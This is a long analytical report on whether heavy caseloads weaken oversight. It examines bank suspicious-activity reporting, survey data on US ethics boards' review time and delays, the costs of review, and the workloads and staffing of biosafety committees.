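American data from the period fit the model. Takáts found that banks' yearly filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have turned to other crimes after the September 2001 attacks, so the extra reports may not have caused the decline.

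Better-controlled evidence from Italy suggests otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also predicts that pressure improves reporting until it becomes too strong. But it shows that a rise in the number of reports doesn't by itself prove that they have lost their value.

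Regulators punish universities only for reviewing too little, so universities face the same lopsided incentives as the banks in Takáts's model. A laboratory that registers an experiment whenever it is in doubt behaves like a bank that reports every transfer. The comparison is weaker for those who receive the reports, because a bank's report in the model only flags a transfer, while a registration describes the organism, the inserted gene and the containment. A committee that receives too many registrations still has the information it needs, but not the time to read it.

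The crying-wolf problem is more serious when a committee relies on a label instead of reading the file. If every laboratory ticks the box for "possible hazard", the chair can't use it to identify the more dangerous projects. A form with several levels of hazard would preserve more information, unless researchers all chose the highest level to be safe. Charging a fee for each registration, following Takáts, would discourage needless filings, but also filings from researchers with real doubts.

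### How volume can improve review

A larger caseload can make reviewers better at spotting danger. If 1% of proposals are dangerous, a committee that reviews 30 a year sees a dangerous one about every three years, and its members may have changed in between. A committee that reviews 600 a year sees about six, and it can afford a virologist to read all the virus work. The Institute for Progress makes the same argument for independent boards. Practice should teach reviewers what a dangerous proposal looks like, but it may not remove the rare-target effect, since the professionals in the search experiments shifted their criterion as much as the novices did.

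Merging committees also shortens queues. Suppose two committees can each handle 40 cases a month and each receive 38, so the average wait is 14 days. If they merge into one committee that works twice as fast, it uses the same share of its capacity but handles each case in half the time, and the queue formula gives an average wait of about 7 days. A merged committee can also spread the cost of a full-time safety officer or a good filing system over more proposals.

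These gains come from having more cases of every kind, but the worry about volume is mostly about adding harmless cases. Reviewing a hundred more anonymous surveys gives a board no extra practice with dangerous drug trials, though it might lead to more staff if the institution's budget grows with the caseload.

Harmless proposals do help reviewers in one way, by showing them what ordinary work looks like. A member who has read many *Salmonella* registrations will notice when a laboratory wants to grow a hundred times the usual amount, or asks for a lower biosafety level than other laboratories do. This only works if the member who reads the routine files also reads the suspicious one, or at least talks to the person who does. Delegating the routine files saves members time but takes away some of that experience. The benefit probably also shrinks fairly soon, because the first fifty ordinary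 registrations teach a member much more than the next five hundred.

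## Do busy ethics boards examine proposals less closely?

Detailed national figures from 1995 show that busy ethics boards spent far less time on each new proposal than quiet boards did, both in meetings and outside them. There is much less evidence on whether busy boards also overlooked more dangers.

### The 1995 survey

NIH paid a research firm to evaluate how well the review system was working. The resulting report, *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998), covers 491 boards that had each handled more than ten new proposals in a year. All of them worked under a multiple project assurance, a standing agreement that spared large research institutions from applying to the government again for every study. The survey left out boards that answered only to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

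The firm sent questionnaires to the chair and the responsible official of every board, and to random samples of administrators, members and investigators. At least 80% of the chairs, administrators and officials replied, along with 68% of the members and 53% of the investigators. Bell and colleagues estimated from the chairs' answers that the 491 boards carried out 284,000 reviews a year. These were about 105,000 reviews of new proposals, 116,000 annual reviews of continuing studies, and 63,000 reviews of changes to approved studies. The busier half of the boards did 88% of the work.

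The table compares the tenth of boards with the fewest new proposals and the tenth with the most.

| Measure | Quietest tenth | Busiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| New proposals per board in a year | about 20 | about 700 |
| Members per board | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| Hours of full-board meetings in a year | 8.6 | 50.2 |
| Meeting time for each new full-board proposal | 21.3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Working time for each new proposal, counting everyone involved | 14.9 hours | 7.1 hours |
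| Hours each member gave in a year | 28 | 108 |

The busiest boards had about 34 times as many new proposals as the quietest, but met for only about six times as many hours. They had nearly twice as many members, but adding members doesn't add meeting time when everyone sits through the same agenda.

An average of 21 minutes was unusual even among boards with low caseloads. The tenth of boards with the next-lowest caseloads averaged 14 minutes, and most of the other groups averaged between 4 and 8.

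These numbers are less reliable than they look. About a third of the chairs who reported meeting times were estimating, as were 62% of the members who reported their hours. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, NIH never paid to finish the volume meant to contain the survey's technical details, which makes the results harder to check. The survey also predates the federal suspensions of 1998 to 2002, after which institutions hired many more professional staff, so the division of work may be different today.

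The survey's totals allow a rough check. The busiest boards met for about 50 hours a year and spent two-thirds of that time on new proposals, a little under 60% of which went to the full board. That is just under 5 minutes for each full-board proposal, compared with the published 3. The same calculation gives about 28 minutes for the quietest boards, compared with the published 21. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but the gap between the busiest and quietest boards is about sixfold by this method and sevenfold by the published one.

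### From an hour to eight minutes

Boards in the 1970s seem to have discussed each proposal for much longer. University of Michigan researchers surveyed 61 institutions about proposals their boards reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975. Bell and colleagues report that those boards spent an average of almost an hour of meeting time on each proposal.

They give 21.3 minutes as the figure for 1995, apparently by mistake, since elsewhere in their report that is the average for only the quietest tenth of boards. The average of their ten groups is about 8 minutes. Dividing all the meeting time that the 491 boards spent on new proposals by the number that went to a full board gives 8 to 9 minutes. On these figures, meeting time per proposal fell by more than four-fifths in twenty years, while the average board's new proposals rose from 43 a year to 214.

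The two surveys sampled different boards and asked different questions, so Bell and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The exempt and expedited categories date from 1981, so by 1995 boards could keep many easy cases out of their meetings. The proposals that still reached a meeting should have been harder on average, which makes the drop in discussion time more striking.

About half of the boards in the 1970s assigned each proposal to particular members for close reading, and 80% did so in 1995. A board needs less time to discuss a proposal that two people have already studied, so a shorter discussion does not necessarily mean less scrutiny.

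It is also unclear how much the longer discussions achieved. The most common changes boards made in the 1970s were to consent forms, but the Michigan researchers found no significant difference in average readability or completeness between the original and revised forms, according to the National Academies.

### Reading outside the meeting

Members do much of their work before a meeting, so discussion time understates the scrutiny a proposal gets. Bell and colleagues tried to include this other work by adding up the hours of members, chairs, administrators, clerical staff and the responsible official. By this measure, a new proposal at the busiest boards got about half as much time as one at the quietest, a much smaller gap than the sevenfold difference in meeting time.

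But members also did a smaller share of the work at busier boards, supplying 47% of the hours at the quietest and 26% at the busiest. They spent about 7 hours on each new proposal at the quietest boards and less than 2 at the busiest. Administrative staff spent about 1 hour at the quietest boards and about 3.5 at the busiest. Even counting work outside the meeting, the scientists and laypeople who vote on a proposal therefore gave it nearly four times as much time at the quietest boards.

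For this estimate, Bell and colleagues assumed that members split their hours between new proposals and other work in the same way chairs reported splitting theirs, because the survey asked members only for their total hours.

Whether shifting work to staff weakens scrutiny depends on what the staff do. A clerk can spare board members work by returning a form that omits the drug's dose, but probably can't tell whether a given dose is dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

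Busy boards also had fewer people reviewing each proposal. Members of the quietest boards said they took an active part in reviewing 88% of new proposals, compared with 16% at the busiest boards. Given the average size of these boards, about nine people took part in reviewing a typical proposal at a quiet board and about three at a busy one. Reviewers at busy boards also had less time for each proposal. A member of a busy board gave 108 hours a year and took part in reviewing about 108 new proposals, which allows at most one hour each. A member of a quiet board gave 28 hours and took part in reviewing about 14, which allows at most two hours each.

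Not all nine participants read the proposals carefully, though. Only 36% of members said they usually examined most proposals in depth before a meeting. Another 37% made themselves generally familiar with most of them, and most of the rest skimmed the papers or looked at them during the meeting. Three people who know they are responsible for reviewing a proposal may find as much as nine who each hope that someone else has read it closely.

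Assigning proposals to particular members for review explains part of the difference in meeting time. Among the less busy half of boards, those that did this spent 9 minutes per proposal in meetings, compared with 18 for those that didn't. Among the busier half, it made almost no difference, perhaps because those boards already spent little meeting time on each proposal.

Critics worry that assigned reviewers replace the board's judgment with one person's. Bell and colleagues cite Mishkin's 1994 review of about a dozen boards, which often had little or no discussion when the assigned reviewer raised no concerns. *The Silent Majority* reports a similar pattern in meetings observed at eight of the 25 medical centers with the most NIH funding, where assigned reviewers and chairs contributed a great deal to the discussion of proposals and other members contributed little.

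That paper concludes that smaller boards might do the same work without losing quality. If so, an institution could split a board of twenty into two boards of ten and halve each agenda, which would double the meeting time for each proposal without recruiting anyone. The risk is that a member who is usually silent may be the only one who would object to a dangerous proposal in her field, and that proposal could go to the other board. Observing who talks in ordinary meetings wouldn't show how often this would happen.

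### Did busy boards have easier cases?

The survey provides little evidence that the busiest boards had simpler proposals, which could have justified spending less time on each. Full-board proposals made up nearly the same share of new work at busy and quiet boards. Investigators at busier boards were also more likely to describe their research as clinical or biomedical (69% compared with 55%), and medical research is the most likely to physically harm people.

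Bell and colleagues also sorted boards by their volume and the share of new proposals they exempted or expedited. The figures below are the average working hours per new proposal, counting everyone involved.

| | Fewer proposals exempted or expedited | More proposals exempted or expedited |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter half of boards | 16.1 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Busier half of boards | 8.1 hours | 4.9 hours |

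Boards that used the quick routes more spent less time on the average proposal. But busy boards spent about half as much time per proposal as quiet ones in both columns, so the quick routes don't explain the gap.

Differences among full-board proposals could still matter. Busy boards were somewhat more likely to review multi-center trials, in which many hospitals follow one research plan that somebody else wrote. A board that has seen several trials of similar drugs from the same company can review the next one faster and just as well. But one member of a busy board said in the survey that large multi-center trials were among the most complex and time-consuming proposals the board reviewed.

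The survey didn't measure how much time boards spent on risky proposals. A busy board could average 3 minutes per proposal by spending 1 minute on each of nine proposals and 21 minutes on the tenth, which is the average time the least busy boards spent on a full-board proposal.

The survey also compares different institutions in the same year. A large medical school differs from a small college in staff, funding and research, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to one board when its caseload grows.

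### Did busy boards find fewer faults?

If busy boards read less carefully, they should ask for fewer changes. Investigators reported that issues raised by the board led them to change 49% of the proposals that went to a full board and 24% of those that got expedited review. Bell and colleagues say they point out statistically significant differences between busy and quiet boards where they found them, and they point out none in these rates.

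This counts only slightly against the idea that busy boards approve proposals with little scrutiny. Of the investigators who made changes, 78% changed the consent form and only 6% changed the scientific design. A board in a hurry can still object to jargon in a consent form, because that fault is easy to see in almost any proposal. It takes longer to notice that a study will stop monitoring patients before a side effect is likely to appear.

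Busier boards seem to have fewer reported harms relative to their caseloads. Among boards that had heard of any harm to subjects in their own institution's research, the busier half had 9.3 affected studies per 100 new proposals, and the quieter half had 14. But this comparison is biased against quieter boards because it leaves out the 56% of boards that had heard of no harm.

Suppose ten quiet boards review 20 proposals each, and two of them each hear of one study that harmed someone. The true rate is 2 in 200, or 1 per 100. If the eight boards without a harm are left out of the calculation, the rate becomes 2 in 40, or 5 per 100. A busy board with 500 proposals and the same true rate would expect about five such studies and would almost never be left out, so its rate would stay close to 1 per 100.

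Bell and colleagues concluded that the system gave an adequate level of protection at a reasonable cost, but their evidence was mostly opinion. In their survey, 98% of chairs, 93% of members and 83% of investigators agreed that their board protected the people in its studies. Asked about workload, 47% of members called it heavy but manageable, 46% called it appropriate, and only 4% thought it might be compromising their reviews, though members seldom find out what they missed. One investigator at a busy institution was less confident, describing members with "a 2-foot stack of documents to read in one week".

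One survey question came close to addressing dilution. At the time, NIH required a board to approve each application before its scientific merit was judged, although NIH funded only a fraction of applications. The survey described an alternative in which boards would review only the applications that scored well enough to have a chance of funding. Respondents split about evenly on whether this would change their board's procedures. Of the chairs who expected a change, a substantial majority said they would spend the saved labor on other work, such as new high-risk proposals, instead of cutting their total effort.

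Those chairs apparently believed that unnecessary reviews were taking time away from examining dangerous studies. But their questionnaire answers don't show what their boards would have done with the saved hours, and the boards could just as well have used them to clear a backlog. The other half, who expected no change, may have thought their boards already gave risky work enough time.

### The Inspector General's warning

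In the same month as Bell and colleagues' reassuring report, the HHS Office of Inspector General warned that the effectiveness of ethics boards was "in jeopardy". Its staff had gathered information from representatives of about 75 boards, visited six academic medical centers, attended meetings and accompanied FDA inspectors. They concluded that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise", especially at many of the larger institutions.

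Staff found that boards under pressure neglected continuing review, their check on studies already under way. Members often had time only for the required formalities. This fits the 1995 survey, in which boards had more annual reviews to do than new proposals but spent only 13% of their meeting time on them, compared with 66% on new proposals. The busiest boards put 1.3 hours of total work into each annual review, compared with 2.8 hours at the quietest.

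Earlier, the office had looked at trials of four experimental medical devices and found weaknesses in board oversight of all four. In one case researchers implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved, and in another they continued for six weeks after the board had suspended the study. These were failures of protection, but researchers can ignore a board's decision whether or not the board is busy.

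The HHS Office of Inspector General did not audit any boards or investigate any particular cases, and it said it was neither documenting nor suggesting widespread harm to research subjects. Two professional associations complained that some of its wording was still too alarming for the method it had used. Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the office should have investigated further. The office softened some terms but kept its conclusion.

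Four months later, the inspector general asked whether boards with low caseloads had the same problems. *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* (Brown, 1998) drew on interviews with 12 hospital boards that each handled fewer than 125 new proposals a year, with a median of 44. These boards may not be typical, because participants in the earlier inquiry had suggested them.

Brown concluded that boards with few proposals also reviewed too much, too quickly and with too little expertise, although she rated this problem as moderate for them. Many had less than one full-time employee for all their administrative work. If a board with 44 proposals a year can be short of time, the number of proposals can't be the whole explanation. The shortage also depends on staff and hours, which an institution can increase without reviewing fewer proposals.

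Some experts told Brown that quiet boards, which review very few proposals, never develop a "perception of risk", a sense of how dangerous one study is compared with others. A consultant described watching a quiet board review a gene-therapy study without discussing the ethical issues she found controversial. So the 21 minutes quiet boards spent on each proposal may overstate how closely they examined it. Busy boards had more experience but less time, and it isn't clear from these reports which mattered more.

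Brown put the number of boards in the United States at 3,000 to 5,000. A later national survey of institutions with federally approved protection programs counted 2,728 boards in 2005 and 2006, and 3,853 in 2008. These counts are not comparable with the 491 boards of 1995, which were only the more active boards at institutions with one kind of federal agreement. Like the 1995 survey, the later one found a substantially larger workload per person at institutions that did a lot of research.

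### Proposals with known faults

Boards rarely try to measure how many real faults they catch. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Review* called for better data on the harms that people suffer in social and behavioral research. It also criticized the lack of any way to track changes in how boards operate, such as how many use expedited review appropriately. RAND's *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics* (2019) surveyed chairs, administrators, members and investigators before the revised Common Rule took full effect, and compared the answers with the 1995 survey where possible. People's opinions of their board's effectiveness don't show what it overlooked.

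Two older studies, both summarized by the National Academies, checked boards' judgments more directly. In one, a federal committee investigating Cold War radiation experiments examined 125 studies that government agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people read the documents for each study and rated its ethical problems from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or a 5, and all of those posed more than minimal risk. Common faults included consent forms that hinted at benefits patients were very unlikely to get and weak safeguards for people who might not be able to decide for themselves.

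If those ratings were fair, about 17 risky studies went ahead with serious ethical problems, which is strong evidence that the system let faults through in the studies that mattered most. But the committee worked from documents, and researchers may have fixed some problems without recording it. Radiation research also made up 84 of the 125 studies, so 14% isn't a national rate.

In the other check, Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three research plans to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 agreed to review them. They gave each plan serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they didn't consistently identify the same defects. The boards knew they were taking part in a study, which probably made them more careful than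 usual.

A board chair who took part objected that judging scientific design isn't an ethics board's job. If other boards agreed with him, some of them missed the design flaws because they weren't looking for them. Cutting such a board's caseload would give its members more time to read consent forms but wouldn't help them catch design flaws.

Neither study, as the National Academies describe them, compared busy boards with quiet ones. Goldman and Katz had only 22 boards, too few to make that comparison well. Suppose 8 of 11 quiet boards caught a planted flaw but only 4 of 11 busy ones did. Even if caseload made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

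Detecting a smaller difference would take a much bigger study. A researcher who sent each board one proposal would need about 350 quiet boards and 350 busy ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% of flaws caught to 60%. That is more than the whole population that Bell and colleagues studied. Sending each board several proposals would somewhat reduce the number of boards needed.

Bell and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which Doob sent one of nine sample proposals to each of 375 universities and found that some boards approved the same kind of violation that others rejected. Researchers could repeat that study and record each board's caseload to see whether busier boards approve such violations more often.

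## Does a larger caseload make review slower and costlier?

Ethics review seems to take longer when each staff member has more proposals to handle. Large boards get more proposals but also have more staff, so they aren't generally slower, and they spend much less on each review than small boards do.

### Five campuses in California

The most direct evidence on delay comes from the University of California, where IRB directors wanted to know what slowed their own offices. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 drug and medical device trials that boards on five campuses received and approved in 2014. It divided the wait for approval into administrative review, when staff prepare a file for the committee, and committee review, which ends with approval.

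Administrative review and the overall approval process both took longer where each staff member handled more protocols. Offices with more certified staff were faster. Administrative review was also shorter where committees met more often, which Caligiuri and colleagues call a queuing effect. Presumably, finished files wait less time for the next meeting.

Caligiuri and colleagues tested staffing and meeting schedules on only 205 of the 807 trials, all late-stage studies running at several sites, so that they could compare campuses fairly. Staffing differs by office, and there were only five campuses, so anything else that set the busy offices apart could have caused the delay. They didn't adjust for how much research each campus does, and they don't report how many days an extra protocol adds. The link with meeting frequency is the weakest, because chance alone would produce a link that strong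 more than 2 times in 100, and their threshold was 1 in 100.

Counting only trials that a board both received and approved in 2014 also left out the slowest ones. A trial submitted in October could count only if the board approved it within three months. Caligiuri and colleagues credit monthly feedback for the drop in median approval time from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. If the quarters refer to submission dates, the missing slow trials could explain part of that drop.

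Review times also differed between committees on the same campus. Three of the 15 committees took a median of 57 days over committee review, while the other 12 took 28.5 days. The three slow committees reviewed 30% of the trials but accounted for 82% of the unusually long reviews. Caligiuri and colleagues suggest that their members may have had more work, known less about the subject, or competed to find errors. The researchers didn't test these explanations or measure the quality of the reviews, so the slow committees could have been overloaded or more careful.

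Other offices caused much of the wait. On two campuses, half the trials needed three or more separate approvals, such as biosafety review or a check on who would pay for patients' care. The median approval there took 85 days, compared with 58 on the three campuses where 15% of trials needed that many.

Caligiuri and colleagues also cite a survey of 43 research sites and more than 1,400 protocols, in which high-volume sites with experienced staff approved studies faster. This is consistent with their own finding, because a large office can have a light caseload per person.

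Monthly figures from a single office are easy to misread. According to VCU's *HRPP Metrics for January – March 2026*, Virginia Commonwealth University had 26 exempt and expedited studies in January, 18 in February and 12 in March, and the median wait fell from 43 days to 34.5 and then 18. But if the university grouped studies by month of submission, the March figure could include only reviews it had finished by the time it made the chart, leaving out slower ones.

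### Do harmless studies wait as long as risky ones?

Exempt studies are usually approved much sooner than full-board studies, but expedited studies sometimes take as long as full-board ones. The table gives median calendar days from submission to approval. The national figures come from the main US accrediting body, and Indiana University publishes them beside its own. The other recent figures are from Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* and *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025), UT Southwestern, and Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026).

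| Where and when | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center, 2009 to 2011 | 82 | 85 | 131 |
| Accredited US institutions, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | not given | 62 | 59 |
| UT Southwestern, monthly medians, December 2023 to December 2024 | 9 to 25 | 24 to 51 | 38 to 85 |
| Mount Sinai, third quarter of 2025 | not given | 36 | 60 |
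| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |

At Mount Sinai, the median time for expedited studies rose from 42 days in 2023 to 62 in 2024, then fell to 36 by the third quarter of 2025. The full-board median changed much less, at 55, 59 and 60 days for the same periods. Expedited studies may be the first to be delayed when an office is stretched, because they wait until a reviewer gets to them, while full-board studies have a meeting date. This pattern is consistent with an office protecting its dangerous cases from delay, but the figures don't show why the times changed.

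The choice of board can affect review time more than the level of review does. At ten of the largest VA boards, a sample of 277 protocols took an average of 112 days to review. Expedited reviews were 44 days shorter than full-board reviews, but the slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest after adjusting for the type of review. Exempt studies were not measurably faster because a separate research committee also had to review them.

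Researchers cause some of the delay themselves. At the VA center in the table, investigators' slow replies to requested changes accounted for 80% of the extreme delays. In New South Wales, applications spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 32 of them with the researchers, according to Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*

Committees can also move faster when they give a study priority. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* reports a median of 10.5 days for 28 pandemic studies in 2020, compared with 98 days for 443 ordinary studies a year earlier. The committees' own share of that time was 8 days for the pandemic studies and 50 for the others. British committees must give an opinion within 60 days, and *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* reports that they consistently do. A committee with a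 deadline like this can't let its queue grow when it gets more work.

### Why reviews cost less at large boards

The health economist Todd Wagner surveyed boards at VA hospitals and their affiliates. He published costs per action of $2,781 for small boards, $416 for medium ones and $187 for large ones, according to Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability*. An action is a review of any kind, including amendments, renewals and reports of harm. Small boards handled up to 151 actions a year, and large ones more than 1,637.

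One explanation is economies of scale, since even a board with fifty actions a year needs an administrator, an office and a trained chair. Wagner suggested that the smallest boards consider joining a larger board nearby.

High-volume boards may also do less work on each case. Relias Media describes a second study, by the health economist Margaret Byrne, in which members at high-volume institutions spent about a third less time reviewing each protocol. Byrne couldn't tell whether high-volume boards were rushed or low-volume boards were inefficient, because nobody had measured the quality of their reviews.

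An earlier report on the VA survey, *The cost of operating institutional review boards (IRBs) in the VA* (Wagner, Chadwick and Cruz, 2002), bears more directly on dangerous proposals because it separates complex protocols from simple ones. Chairs of small boards reported spending an average of 240 minutes on a complex protocol, and chairs of large boards reported 96. For a simple protocol, the averages were 55 and 42 minutes. If these differences are real, large boards spend less time than small ones mainly on complex protocols, where a board that protected its risky cases would cut the least. But only 76 chairs answered the survey, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

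The cost figures also exaggerate the gap because large boards handle more minor actions. In the 2002 report, reports of harm and quickly approved amendments made up more than half of the actions at large boards and about a fifth at small ones. Dividing each board's whole budget by its number of new studies gives about $3,700 per study at a small board and $680 at a large one, a fivefold gap compared with fifteenfold per action. The true difference for similar work probably lies in between, since amendments also cost money to review and large boards have more of them.

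Reviews cost less at large boards, but administrators there were less likely to call their offices understaffed. Wagner and colleagues found that 62% did, compared with 77% at medium boards and 76% at small ones.

Giving low-risk studies a quicker, expedited review doesn't always save money. *IRB costs are greater than previous estimates* (2005) describes a survey of 63 academic medical centers in which an expedited review cost more on average than a full one. Jeremy Sugarman, the survey's lead author, explained that the people who do expedited reviews are probably paid more.

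### What delay does to research

Slow review can keep researchers out of a study or drive away their collaborators. *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* quotes a hospital consultant whose board took so long to approve an international trial that the trial was about to close, so the hospital withdrew. The head of a private research firm counted at least three recent cases in which foreign collaborators had backed out because of slow review. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that approval in Hungary took more than two years, including a rejection and an appeal, and came too late to recruit centers there. These cases show that delay can stop research, but not how often it does or whether heavy caseloads caused the delays.

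Researchers may also try to avoid review. In the VA survey, 20% of administrators said investigators at least sometimes tried to get around filing amendments, and 14% said investigators tried to bundle many projects under one approval. Both would weaken scrutiny, since a board can't judge a project hidden inside another. The survey didn't cover whether slow review was the reason.

Offices have incentives to work faster. Mount Sinai's dashboard shows a rise in turnaround time in red and a fall in green, so even a good question from a reviewer makes the office look worse if it adds a week to a study. Staff also face strains other than caseload. In JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*, a speaker named Mooso linked burnout to universities' habit of making the IRB office responsible for all research compliance. None of these sources measured whether tired or hurried staff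 missed more faults.

### Lives lost to slow review

The best-known estimate of what delay costs in lives comes from Whitney and Schneider (2011). Hunter explains their calculation, which concerns ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Whitney and Schneider multiplied four numbers:

19,633 eligible US patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months of delay × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

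The printed inputs give about 6,600, so Whitney and Schneider presumably rounded them. The eight months reflect slower American enrollment, not time in a review queue. Whitney and Schneider attributed the slower enrollment to the requirement that American doctors, unlike British doctors, obtain fully informed consent. A board with no other studies to review would have caused the same delay, so the estimate is not evidence about the effect of caseloads.

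Hunter raises three objections. First, researchers should ask for proper consent even if no regulation requires it, so regulation isn't responsible for the time that takes. Second, most trials don't find a treatment as good as this one, and delaying a trial of a useless drug doesn't cause any deaths. Third, researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly changes.

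The last objection is weaker than the others. If every trial starts two months late, researchers may still complete as many trials each year, but patients get each new treatment two months later than they could have. The loss is much smaller than the ISIS-2 figure implies, but it continues as long as treatments keep improving.

In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) argued that delays for ethics approval cause far more deaths than they prevent. But much of his evidence concerns the approval of drugs for sale, and drug regulators, not ethics boards, control that step. For example, China typically approved drugs for rare diseases nearly three years after the United States did.

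Min-Fu Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that IRB review delays trials. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026), Pearce pointed to Real-Time IRB, a project that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. That is good evidence that boards can avoid much of the wait, but it doesn't show that anyone died because of the delay. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn reviewed the wider literature and concluded that review burdens research, but that the evidence is too limited to estimate by how much.

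### Delay compared with poor judgment

There is moderate evidence that heavy workloads cause delay. The California study measured delay directly, and its result fits the queue formula, in which waits lengthen quickly as staff approach full capacity. But the study covers only five campuses, and boards differ enough from one another to hide a modest effect of workload.

The evidence that heavy workloads cause poor judgment is weaker, even though the measured differences are bigger. In the 1995 survey, the busiest boards spent about a seventh as much meeting time on each full-board proposal as the quietest boards did. But good judgment depends on more than time, and no study described here compared how many faults busy and quiet boards found in the same dangerous proposals. An institution that hires more staff can therefore reasonably expect shorter waits, but it can only guess whether its board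 will also catch more dangers.

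## Have biosafety committees missed dangerous work while reviewing routine work?

Biosafety committees may well have missed dangerous work, but no survey or document described here links a miss to a heavy caseload. Since 2004, outsiders and biosafety staff have reported poor records, small teams, and federal rules that didn't require committee review of some hazardous research. The surveys seldom included the number of proposals a committee reviewed, so they couldn't be used to test whether routine work weakened the review of dangerous work.

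### Why agendas fill with routine work

Since 1976, scientists at institutions that receive NIH money have generally needed a committee's approval before altering a laboratory organism's DNA, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Requiring review based on the technique was reasonable when the technique was new and nobody knew its dangers, but laboratories now use it every day, mostly on organisms with a long safety record.

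In a letter to NIH, ABSA International (2026), the main association of biosafety professionals, called the present system "primarily molecule/technique-triggered" and asked for one based on risk. It attached comments from its 2025 and 2026 surveys of biosafety professionals. One person asked why a committee must meet to review the purchase of a genetically modified pig but not a modified rodent, since a rodent would escape more easily. Another wanted an exemption for zebrafish, which can't survive outside a heated facility. A third said researchers who use a low-risk virus to carry genes into mice must return to the full committee whenever they change the gene.

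Universities also add to their committees' routine work. Ohio State University requires a protocol for all human blood, tissue and cell lines, even if the project involves no altered DNA. Researchers there must also register modified animals they buy from a supplier, because breeding them could produce a new strain that does need approval.

The rule in George Mason University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)* covers human and primate cell lines, microbes that the university calls low risk, and work that NIH exempts. The biosafety officer approves projects at biosafety level 1, and the full committee reviews those at level 2 or above. NIH doesn't allow delegated review of work that its guidelines require a committee to review, so the officer's approval should be enough only for projects that the guidelines exempt or don't cover.

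UC Davis' *January 2013 Minutes* (2013) record one such item, a project that used human cells at biosafety level 2 and no infectious agents. The committee approved it by nine votes to none. Nine people therefore had to take part in a decision about a very common kind of laboratory work, although the vote doesn't show how long they spent on it.

Reviewing more than the federal guidelines require can also make a committee more useful. The NIH guidelines don't cover unmodified natural pathogens. Ohio State's rule covers human pathogens as well as cell lines, so its committee reviews that work. ABSA wants NIH to extend its guidelines to unmodified agents in Risk Group 2 and above. One ABSA respondent warned that most laboratory infections happen during moderate-risk work, which committees could easily come to treat as routine.

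Experts also disagree about what committees should review. When NIH met with biosafety experts from the American Society for Microbiology in February 2026, some said that committees shouldn't review plant research outside biomedicine. Others said that without this review, nobody would check plant work that doesn't need an agriculture department permit (NIH, 2026).

### Caseloads and staffing

There is no good national figure for how much of a committee's work is routine. The closest is one committee chair's estimate, passed on by an ABSA respondent, that one member or the biosafety officer could approve 75% of everything the committee handled. That institution does little high-risk research, so the share is probably lower at a university with many pathogen laboratories.

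Suppose a committee oversees 300 active projects and, like George Mason's, renews each one every three years. It would have about 100 renewals a year, or about eight at each monthly meeting, plus any new proposals. If a 90-minute meeting covered only renewals, each would get about 11 minutes. If three-quarters of the renewals were handled outside the meeting, the remaining two would get about 45 minutes each. Ohio State saves some of this time by reviewing exempt protocols once and not requiring renewals for them.

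Even the number of committees is uncertain. An ABSA respondent searched the web, found more than 2,500 committees registered with NIH and between 150 and 1,500 laboratories at biosafety level 3, and asked NIH to check the figures. An average would also conceal wide variation. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, which reports a national survey of how committees are organized, describes vast differences in the size, scope and needs of the institutions they serve.

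A survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals in March and April 2024 provides better staffing data. The researchers sent it to 1,096 ABSA affiliates and contacts that committees had listed with NIH. Of these, 541 answered at least some questions, and the researchers dropped 21 who worked outside the United States. Among the 392 who reported the size of their institution's biosafety and biosecurity team, 43% said it had two people or fewer, and 35% said it had five or more.

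Larger teams were more common at institutions with riskier research. The survey asked about dual-use research of concern, meaning work whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. The table shows how the answers varied with team size.

| Team size | Institution does dual-use research of concern | Institution reviews more dual-use work than federal policy requires |
|---|---|---|
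| 1 | 14% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 45% |
| 3 | 21% | 49% |
| 4 | 43% | 66% |
| 5 or more | 56% | 56% |

People on teams of five or more also rated their institution's system for reporting violations, such as a hotline or an online form, higher than people who worked alone did. The average ratings were 3.99 and 3.32 out of 5.

More staff may lead to better scrutiny, but other explanations fit these results equally well. Institutions that take on dangerous research have to hire people to manage it, so the research may be the reason they have more staff. The ratings are respondents' opinions of their own workplaces, and several respondents may have worked at the same one. The researchers didn't ask how many proposals each committee handled, so a team of five with 1,000 projects looks better staffed than a team of two with 50.

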